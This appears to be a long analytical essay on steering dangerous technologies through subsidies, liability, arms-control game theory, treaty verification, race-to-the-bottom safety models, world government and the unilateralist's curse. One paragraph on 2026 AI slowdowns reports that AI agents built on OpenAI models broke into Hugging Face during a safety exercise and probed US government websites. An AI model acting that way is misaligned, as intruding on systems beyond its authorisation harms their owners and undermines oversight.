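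The subsidies caused only part of the fall in solar panel prices. Measured in dollars, most of the fall came before 2000, when American and Japanese public research and small markets such as satellites supported the industry. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so rising sales are partly a result of falling prices as well as a cause. In 2018, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik tried to separate the causes by calculating how factors such as silicon, efficiency and factory size affected the cost of a panel. They concluded that policies to enlarge the market had contributed a great deal, because they encouraged private research and larger factories.

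The industry did relocate to China, whose manufacturers took most of the market. Q-Cells, a German company that had been the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. The policy was disappointing as a way to create German jobs, but it succeeded in steering technology, because a cheap panel made in China replaces as much coal as one made in Germany.

German legislators had also set a much higher rate for solar power than for wind, which many economists advise against. A carbon tax would have left that choice to the market, where solar could hardly have competed because it was then one of the most expensive ways to reduce emissions.

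Friedrich Hayek made the classic objection to such choices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know their own trade and circumstances, and that no planner can collect it. Markets use this knowledge through prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. Applied to technology, the argument is that many entrepreneurs should try many things and customers should decide which survive.

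*When technologies can't evolve*, an essay on the blog Soft Machines, argues that markets improve on what already exists but neglect large projects that take longer than investors will wait. It accepts that phone apps can evolve through the market, because thousands of people can write them cheaply, but not airliners, which cost tens of billions of dollars before anyone buys one. It cites an estimate that developing the Haber-Bosch process cost $100 million in 1919 prices, about half of which came from the German government.

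States have paid for important technologies, but that history doesn't show that officials know which ones to choose. In 1980 the US Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which could offer guaranteed prices for fuel made from coal, much as Germany later did for solar power. Oil prices fell, and the corporation closed within six years. These two cases, one a success and the other a failure, are too few to estimate how often such support works.

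Acemoglu wants officials to correct the market without picking winners. He rejects both older industrial policy, which assumed that officials could identify promising sectors, and the economist Mariana Mazzucato's view that governments can innovate as well as companies can. Hayek's argument is compatible with this position. The price of tin reflects what people will pay for it, but not the harm that smoke from its production does to other people's lungs. A tax on the smoke adds that information to the price and leaves manufacturers to find the best response.

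### Research grants and promised purchases

A tax may not be enough when officials want a protection that nobody would buy. They can pay for the research directly, but the figures in Popp's draft are discouraging. Companies spent about $1 million on research for each new patent, while the federal government would have had to spend over $100 million more to bring about one additional private patent.

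The comparison is not quite fair. Under President Reagan the government cut its energy research and concentrated on early work that companies considered too risky. In *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To*, Popp finds that later inventors were more likely to cite government patents filed in or after 1981, and that patents building on these were 30% more likely to be cited in turn. A simple count of private patents leaves out this influence. Public money probably does the most good where companies would not have done the work themselves.

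With a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist. It pays nothing if everyone fails, and it doesn't have to guess which company will succeed. But the promise must be large. If developing a vaccine costs $500 million and has a one-in-five chance of success, a company needs a profit of more than $2.5 billion from success to make the attempt worthwhile. The company must also trust the government, which may be tempted to haggle once the development money has been spent.

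The best-known commitment covered vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation set aside $1.5 billion to add to the price of doses for poor countries. Manufacturers received $7 for each early dose and at most $3.50 afterwards, and the first children were vaccinated under the scheme in 2010. But an older version was already on sale, and companies had nearly finished developing the new ones. The scheme is therefore better evidence that commitments can increase production than that they can lead to inventions.

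A commitment also requires the buyer to describe the product in advance, which is possible for a vaccine against a known bacterium. For a danger nobody has identified, a government could at most promise to buy something general, such as equipment that removes viruses from indoor air.

### Liability and the price of a catastrophe

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to look for precautions. Suppose a $1 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. That prevents an expected $2 million of damage, so a company that must pay for all the damage will take the precaution. But a company with only $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it an expected $400,000 and it will not take it.

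Compulsory insurance can discourage carelessness, because an insurer that has to cover the full damage will charge careless companies more. But insurers may refuse to cover the largest accidents. Since 1957 American law has limited what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst case.

Liability can also discourage useful inventions. In the early 1990s, after lawsuits over faulty jaw implants, large chemical companies stopped selling certain plastics to implant makers because the sales were tiny compared with the possible damages. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that inventors then patented considerably fewer medical implants.

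The hardest case is a catastrophe that has never happened. Courts assess damage afterwards, which would be impossible if humanity were extinct. A tax has to be set beforehand, which requires estimating the probability of the catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists differed about fivefold on the probability of a deadly engineered pandemic by 2030. If such a pandemic killed 80 million people and officials valued each life at $1 million, the expected damage would be $200 billion on the superforecasters' estimate and nearly $1 trillion on the specialists'. Officials would still have to decide how much of that sum to charge each laboratory.

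An error of that size may be tolerable if harm grows steadily with use, since a carbon tax that is somewhat too low leads to somewhat too much warming, but not if one more user could set off a disaster. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when officials are unsure of the costs of compliance, a limit on quantity is safer than a tax if the damage rises steeply. The speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose is a limit of this kind, as are a licence that few laboratories can get and a cap on how much of a dangerous material anyone may own. To set such limits, officials must judge where the danger begins, but they do not have to put a monetary value on the end of civilisation.

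### Incumbents and voters

In the model, a subsidy ends when clean technology catches up, but in practice companies and workers come to depend on it and lobby to keep it. Since 2005, the United States has required fuel suppliers to mix biofuel, mostly maize ethanol, into petrol. In 2022 Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated that maize ethanol causes at least as much carbon pollution as petrol once farmers' extra ploughing is included. Other researchers dispute this, but politicians from maize-growing states would defend the rule either way.

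Established companies can benefit from safety rules as well. A licence that costs $10 million a year adds 10 cents to each product for a company that sells 100 million a year, but $10 for a newcomer that sells one million. A large company may therefore support an expensive rule that does little for safety, which is one route to regulatory capture.

Better design can reduce capture but can't remove it. A uniform tax on measured pollution gives lobbyists less to argue over than a list of approved technologies. Legislators can also write the end of a subsidy into the law. Germany's scheme, for instance, lowered the guaranteed price for electricity from new solar panels from year to year, though manufacturers still fought over how fast it should fall.

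Opposition to steering comes from households as well as companies, so politicians who dismiss it all as lobbying will misjudge it. Bigio, Känzig and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon Pricing and Inequality*, estimate that when carbon policy raises energy prices by 1%, the average household loses the equivalent of about 0.5% of three years' consumption, mostly through lower earnings from work. A rebate on energy bills would therefore leave much of the loss uncompensated. Younger, poorer and less educated households lose more, especially in southern and eastern Europe.

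Opposition also weakens a tax's effect before anyone repeals it, because inventors can't be sure the tax will last. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it two years later. An inventor whose battery will take ten years to reach the market, and will be profitable only with the tax, may work on something else.

### Technology that replaces workers

Korinek and Stiglitz extend the idea of directing innovation to cover technologies that lower wages. They consider a government that cannot simply take money from the rich and give it to the poor, but can influence which technologies firms choose. It should subsidise an innovation if it raises the earnings of those who most need the money, and tax it if the gains go mainly to those who need them least.

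In one of their examples, either machines or workers can perform each task in the economy, and the owners of the machines receive a share of output equal to the share of tasks that machines perform. Suppose output is highest when firms automate 40% of tasks, which is also what competitive firms would choose:

| Tasks automated | Total output | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
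| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 79.7 | 71.8 | 8.0 |

Cutting automation from 40% to 30% of tasks shrinks the economy by about 2 units but gives workers 8.5 more. Cutting it from 20% to 10% makes even the workers poorer. Steering is a second-best policy here because a government that could transfer 8.5 units to workers at no cost would let firms automate 40% of tasks, leaving owners with 31.5 units instead of the 29.4 they get when automation is cut to 30%.

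Firms in this example produce as much as possible, so they make no mistake that a tax on harm could correct. The only objection is to who gets the output. But Korinek and Stiglitz find that when workers have bargaining power, firms may choose a less productive technology because it makes workers easier to replace. Steering firms away from that choice could raise both output and wages.

Hayek's objection is serious here because it can be hard to tell which inventions help workers. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which replace drivers, with AI assistants that guide less skilled workers through complicated tasks. But his draft with Stiglitz shows that a tool can lower workers' pay by making them more productive. Ride-hailing apps let drivers spend less time looking for passengers,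 so the same drivers can offer more rides. If passengers do not want that many more rides, each driver's work becomes less valuable. The draft suggests that this has probably happened. A subsidy for AI assistants could likewise lower the pay of the workers who use them.

Some of Korinek's proposals avoid this difficulty. Governments usually tax work more heavily than machinery, which gives firms a reason to automate even when machines are no better. Lower taxes on work would reduce that incentive without requiring officials to classify inventions. He also wants works councils, which represent employees inside a company, to have a say in which technologies the company adopts, since employees often know what a new machine will do to their jobs.

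In the 2026 version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the benefits of steering rise at first as technology devalues labour, then decline beyond a critical point. If machines can do almost everything more cheaply than people, hardly any choice of technology will make work well paid, and governments do better by redistributing income than by steering technology to raise wages. Any steering at that stage would aim more at human well-being than at productivity.

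### When there is no safer substitute

Solar power can replace coal power because it provides the same electricity. Many dangerous technologies have no such substitute, because the property that makes them useful also makes them dangerous. The viruses used in gene therapy, for example, must be able to enter human cells. Customers of AI companies likewise pay for general capability, which also makes the systems dangerous. A tax can make such technologies more expensive, but it gives inventors no obvious alternative to work on.

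Inventors can still make a dangerous technology less harmful, for example with filters for laboratory air. Acemoglu and colleagues examine a version of their model in which clean research only reduces the pollution from existing machines and can't replace them. Subsidies still prevent disaster, but the government has to pay them permanently because the filters never become profitable enough to spread without support. The subsidies also slow growth by drawing scientists away from other work. They could still be worthwhile if the filters are cheap, but they lack the main attraction of the energy subsidies, which can eventually end.

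Even a good substitute leaves some of the old technology in use. With an elasticity of 4, four doublings of clean productivity reduce dirty production by about 99%. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions that much would be a great success, since forests and oceans can absorb a small amount. But a 99% reduction, like an incomplete ban, might not be enough for a technology that a single user could use to cause a catastrophe.

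Companies are also more likely to oppose a restriction when their product has no substitute. The chemical companies that made CFCs expected to sell the replacements, which made it easier for governments to agree on the Montreal Protocol. A company whose product has no replacement would lose its whole market, so it has a strong reason to fight the restriction or move to a country without one.

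## Managing relations between states

A company that moves abroad to escape a restriction needs a government willing to take it in. Governments are often willing, because they fear that a rival will get the technology first. A state can license its own laboratories, but its citizens remain exposed to accidents in foreign ones. If the technology is useful in war, a state that gives it up alone may also be weaker than one that keeps it.

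### When mutual restraint can hold

Suppose two states each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back. In the tables below, the first number in each pair is the value of the result to state A and the second is its value to state B. In the first table, each state would most like to race alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

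If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and so does B. Each ends up with 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each state would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

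In the second table, each state likes mutual restraint best:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. If both states hold back, neither gains by changing its mind, but the same is true if both race. When A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A should hold back if

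4p + 1 × (1 − p) > 3p + 2 × (1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 50%. Two governments that both want restraint will still race if each is only 40% sure of the other. Here an inspection or a reassuring first step can change the outcome.

Which table applies depends largely on what governments believe about the technology. The first applies to a government that expects the winner to dominate the world for decades, and the second to one that expects the winner to perish along with the loser. The two governments may also disagree, and if either would rather race while the other holds back, the other's goodwill is not enough to keep both from racing.

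Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can become easier if the states face it every year. A state that cheats gets 4 a year instead of 3 until its rival notices, and then 2 instead of 3 once both are racing. If the rival notices within a year, the cheater soon loses more than it gained. If the rival takes ten years to notice, the gain is canceled only after another ten years of racing. If the technology settles the contest in the first year, the threat of a later race doesn't deter cheating.

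Other countries can also penalise a state that races alone. A penalty of 1.5 lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The penalty still depends on someone detecting that the state is racing.

### How a race erodes safety

States and companies in a race also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for AI, but the model fits any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

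Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where the score is

capability − safety.

If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its project has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing to that rival is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

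Armstrong and colleagues look for the levels of safety at which no team would gain by changing its own choice. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of

µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. Their formulas for better-informed teams are longer, but they imply these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
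|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

It is no surprise that enmity and extra competitors raise the risk, but information raises it too. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 1. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level slightly more than 0.3 below the leader's. It gets nothing if it loses, so it will do this as long as it can keep any safety at all. The leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3, at which point the runner-up could catch up only by causing certain disaster. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is

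lead ÷ enmity,

again up to a maximum of 1. Teams that don't know who is ahead respond to an average rival instead of a close one.

More information can reduce the danger. If both µ and enmity are 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities have a 78% chance of disaster, while two that also know each other's have a 67% chance. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when teams know no capabilities, not even their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams take large risks and they seldom win against many competitors.

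These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team always gains speed by giving up safety, but a careless project may fail and have to start again. The model also leaves out agreements. A state in a stag hunt needs to know whether its rival is holding back, and the result about capabilities is not a reason to avoid finding out. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects and mergers to reduce enmity and the number of competitors, and they warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

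### When inspectors learn too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time because the inspectors would learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. People usually blame the failure of arms control on the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete because unrestricted inspections could remove that fear.

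An agreement therefore has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without letting inspectors learn so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information than keep the agreement.

Suppose a state gains 8 from cheating undetected and loses 12 if inspectors catch it. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 40%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 more to the inspecting state than an attack would be, but every ten percentage points of detection reveal secrets that make an attack worth 2 more. That state will keep the agreement as long as the chance of detection is below 50%. Both states will therefore keep the agreement if the chance of detection is between 40% and 50%. If the secrets made an attack worth 4 more for every ten points, the upper limit would fall to 25% and no inspection regime would work.

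In their model, if inspectors reveal nothing else of military value, the two states can always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat. The difficulty of reaching one therefore depends on what other secrets inspections would reveal. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. But a state could assemble a bomb from that material at many military bases. A dictatorship also has more to hide from inspectors than a country with a free press and private factories.

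Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. It hid much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam. Other countries could not be sure the weapons were gone, which contributed to the 2003 war.

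Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them so it could watch Germany. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could observe for itself. One exception was the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, but they could not freely go inside.

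The three rivalries that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is not rare. But a government that doesn't want an agreement can also use inspections as an excuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that each may hold out for better terms. Agreements with inspections can also break down later. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three other treaties that states had already abandoned, including the one on missiles.

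Civilian uses add to the difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and states don't want to lose the civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a ferry, but a data centre that trains an AI system for cyberattacks may look just like one that trains a translator. An inspector might need to see the software to tell them apart, and the software is what the owner most wants to hide. Counting chips or measuring electricity use reveals less, but it would detect only large projects.

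### Five agreements compared

Five agreements show how much depends on the incentive to comply as well as on inspection:

| Agreement | Main incentives | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Civil nuclear technology, alliances, foreign pressure | Inspections of nuclear material | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Doubtful military value, public disgust | No inspections | Large secret Soviet programme |
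| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Substitutes, trade bans, payments | National reports, measurements of the air | Nearly all the listed chemicals phased out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Limited military value, trade restrictions | Inspections of stockpiles and industry | Declared stockpiles destroyed, some violations |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Little military demand | None | Little interest in the banned weapons |

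The treaties on biological and chemical weapons make the best comparison because both deal with weapons that most people find repugnant. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the biological convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

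Negotiators later spent years drafting rules for visits to biological laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose American defence research and company secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, which is severe in biology because a laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with much the same equipment.

The chemical convention has inspectors, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. But they can only confirm the destruction of weapons that states declare or someone finds. Syria joined in 2013, kept part of its arsenal and used sarin again in 2017. Members can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Even so, Sandberg thinks these weapons could be far more widespread than they are. States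 also gave up less than it may seem, because soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive most chemical attacks.

Nuclear weapons are very valuable to the states that own them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only part of the reason. Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than legal restrictions. The United States, for example, pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop, and both depended on it for protection. North Korea, which had less to lose, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

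The protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before any army had used it widely. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, but permits those that blind by accident or dazzle temporarily. Sandberg reports that there is little interest in the banned weapons, though he notes that dazzling lasers may partly get around the ban. Armies have many other ways to disable soldiers, so states gave up little by accepting the protocol. It shows that early bans are possible under those conditions.

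The Montreal Protocol changed countries' incentives. Its members stopped importing CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside it, and later stopped exporting these chemicals to them. As more countries joined, those outside lost more of their market, a loss much like the penalty of 1.5 for a state that races alone. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these trade measures were essential to the protocol's success. Members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of complying.

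Verification was easy too, because CFCs mix into the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists discovered the violation without entering a factory, so China could not object that the measurements had exposed its military secrets.

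The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that treaties can look more effective than they are because states tend to sign those that require little of them. This argument applies strongly to the ban on blinding lasers but much less to the nuclear treaty, under which some countries gave up weapons they had seriously wanted.

### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

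Companies slowed AI development before governments did. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed US government websites. According to Reuters, the company also shelved a model planned for release in October.

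Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay that September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Neither promise covered the pace of development. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord with President Donald Trump on internal controls and outside auditors.

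OpenAI actually stopped work and gave up time because of trouble with its own systems. The pauses show that a company can hold back when it is worried about its own product. But OpenAI did not need its rivals to stop as well, so the pauses are weak evidence that competitors can hold back together, which Amodei's second step requires.

The United States and China have mostly made commitments. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, but they signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). When they met in Washington in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"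 dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November.

They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. This can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side wants to mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963 even though both were still building missiles.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that for an AI hotline to work, the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and find technical staff to handle the warnings. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes'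 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. China's Xinhua news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported in more general terms that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human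 control.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that they take part before any "major military operation". The second version would let a machine choose targets in a small operation, or in a large one that humans had already approved. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on at least minimal guardrails, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower commitment, that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

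Neither government had publicly committed to slower development by late November. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of the technology. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, which he considers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In Congress, however, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

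Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This is a dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Chip restrictions could make the leader safer by lengthening its lead, but they could also increase enmity. For example, if the lead grows from 0.4 to 0.6 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. The restrictions help only if the lead grows proportionally more than the enmity and the leader spends the extra time on safety.

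AI also lacks several things that have helped states hold back other technologies. Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, mentions a long period of development without profitable products, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. AI companies earn large revenues from each generation of models, and several companies are close to the lead. Governments could still begin by limiting large data centres, because these are visible, like uranium plants.

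### World government and its dangers

Instead of agreements between rival states, Bostrom has suggested a singleton, a single top authority that could prevent them from racing. He counts as a singleton either a government or a set of laws that the powerful obey and enforce on each other. A singleton would remove the payoff of 4 for racing alone, shown in the first table.

Bostrom describes two remedies for black balls: global governance to restrain states and preventive policing to restrain individuals. To show how far the policing might go, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Computers would scan the recordings for signs of weapon-making and alert officers when they found any. He does not recommend this for the present world, but he thinks some possible inventions would leave civilisation no gentler way to survive.

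In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and no great power could veto punishments for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not accept punishments it couldn't veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949. The two governments' fear of each other had made the plan seem necessary, but it also made them reject each other's terms, because each feared what the other could do before the authority was strong enough to protect it.

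An authority that did become strong enough might be impossible to remove. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments have so far had two weaknesses. New leaders may lose faith in the system, as happened after Stalin and Mao died. Freer countries nearby also show people that they could live better, as West German television showed viewers in East Germany. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and technology that prolonged a dictator's life or exposed his critics could delay a change of leader.

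Caplan guesses that a totalitarian world government has a 5% chance of arising in the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one. Someone who accepts these figures, and thinks that such a regime would be as bad as extinction, should want a world government only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 25 percentage points.

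The figures are one man's guesses, and the evidence behind them is thin. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, next to a much richer and freer South Korea, so neither weakness is always fatal. The 25% also covers both a single government that arises by conquest and one that countries freely create with courts and limited powers. Still, the basic objection is strong, because officials who can find and stop every secret laboratory can do the same to every secret meeting of the opposition. Bostrom himself included a repressive world regime among the existential risks he listed in 2002.

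### Many authorities instead of one

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric systems as a way to solve collective action problems without a single ruler. In these systems, many authorities of different sizes make rules for their own areas and adjust to one another. She found that fishermen, farmers and water users often managed shared resources successfully this way, particularly when they could watch each other and punish violations. In 2009 she argued that cities, regions and countries should likewise act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty.

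Polycentric governance answers much of Caplan's objection, because people persecuted by one authority can move to another, and bad rules in one place do not bind everyone. It also lets governments compare different policies. But the fishermen Ostrom studied usually knew each other and could see who was overfishing, whereas rival states hide their weapons, and some would rather win than manage the danger together.

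Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are already partly polycentric. Inspectors check civilian plants, supplier countries restrict exports, and alliances protect states that have no bombs of their own. If three independent checks each miss 30% of secret programmes, fewer than 3% will escape all three. Real checks are less independent, since a government that deceives inspectors may also deceive foreign intelligence agencies.

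A global authority can also have narrow powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants around the world, but it has no army and cannot arrest anyone, so it poses little risk of tyranny. When it finds a serious violation, it can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can veto a punishment.

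## Managing human behaviour

Steering technology also depends on what individuals choose to do, because the Security Council can threaten a government but has no power over a biologist who ignores her own government's rules. Scientists can agree not to do some experiments. Voters and customers can refuse a technology, as Austrians did at Zwentendorf. Police can try to catch the few people who would use a technology to kill. Some philosophers would go further and change what people value, so that fewer people do harm or ignore it.

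These methods need very different amounts of power over other people. A journal editor can discourage an experiment by refusing to publish it, but stopping every would-be mass murderer might require watching everyone.

### When one willing person is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide a touch of home. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other settlers could have introduced rabbits, but their restraint made no difference once Austin had imported his.

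Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each will act if they judge that it would do good. Some will overestimate its value and others underestimate it. The most optimistic person then decides for the whole group, so people take harmful actions too often even if they all mean well and none is biased.

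If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly going ahead, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose ten laboratories have each discovered how to make a virus more deadly, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish the method. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 laboratories, it is about 64%. In practice the chance is lower, because scientists read the same papers and often make the same mistakes. If all ten laboratories always made the same decision, it would be only 5%.

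The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block something good. If ten countries must all ratify a useful treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 40% chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies, one of which is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This doesn't help if they don't know who else could act, or if the evidence is itself the dangerous secret.

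People who can each act alone can also become more cautious. Someone about to do so should ask why nobody else has, just as a sensible auction bidder worries that the winner is usually whoever overestimated the prize. In one example, the true value of an action varies around zero, and each person's estimate contains an error of similar size. If only one person can act, that person should act on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and if four can, above 1 standard deviation.

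The remaining remedy is to defer to the group while keeping one's own opinion, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". People can do this by obeying an existing law or custom, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. Letting the tallest person decide would also work in principle, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. In the example of the ten laboratories, the chance that at least six wrongly favour publication is about three in a million. This protection disappears if the laboratories all make the same mistake. A vote can also be skewed towards action if only those able to act take part, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it.

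In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He would probably have lost a vote among the colleagues who had access to them, since most presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises how many useful acts of this kind there have been, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that history might not have gone better if everyone had deferred to the group. They reply that people may remember the successes more than the failures. They also suggest that scholars used to be too obedient, and that the curse may have corrected for this. But scientists now win prizes for originality, so excessive obedience may have largely gone.

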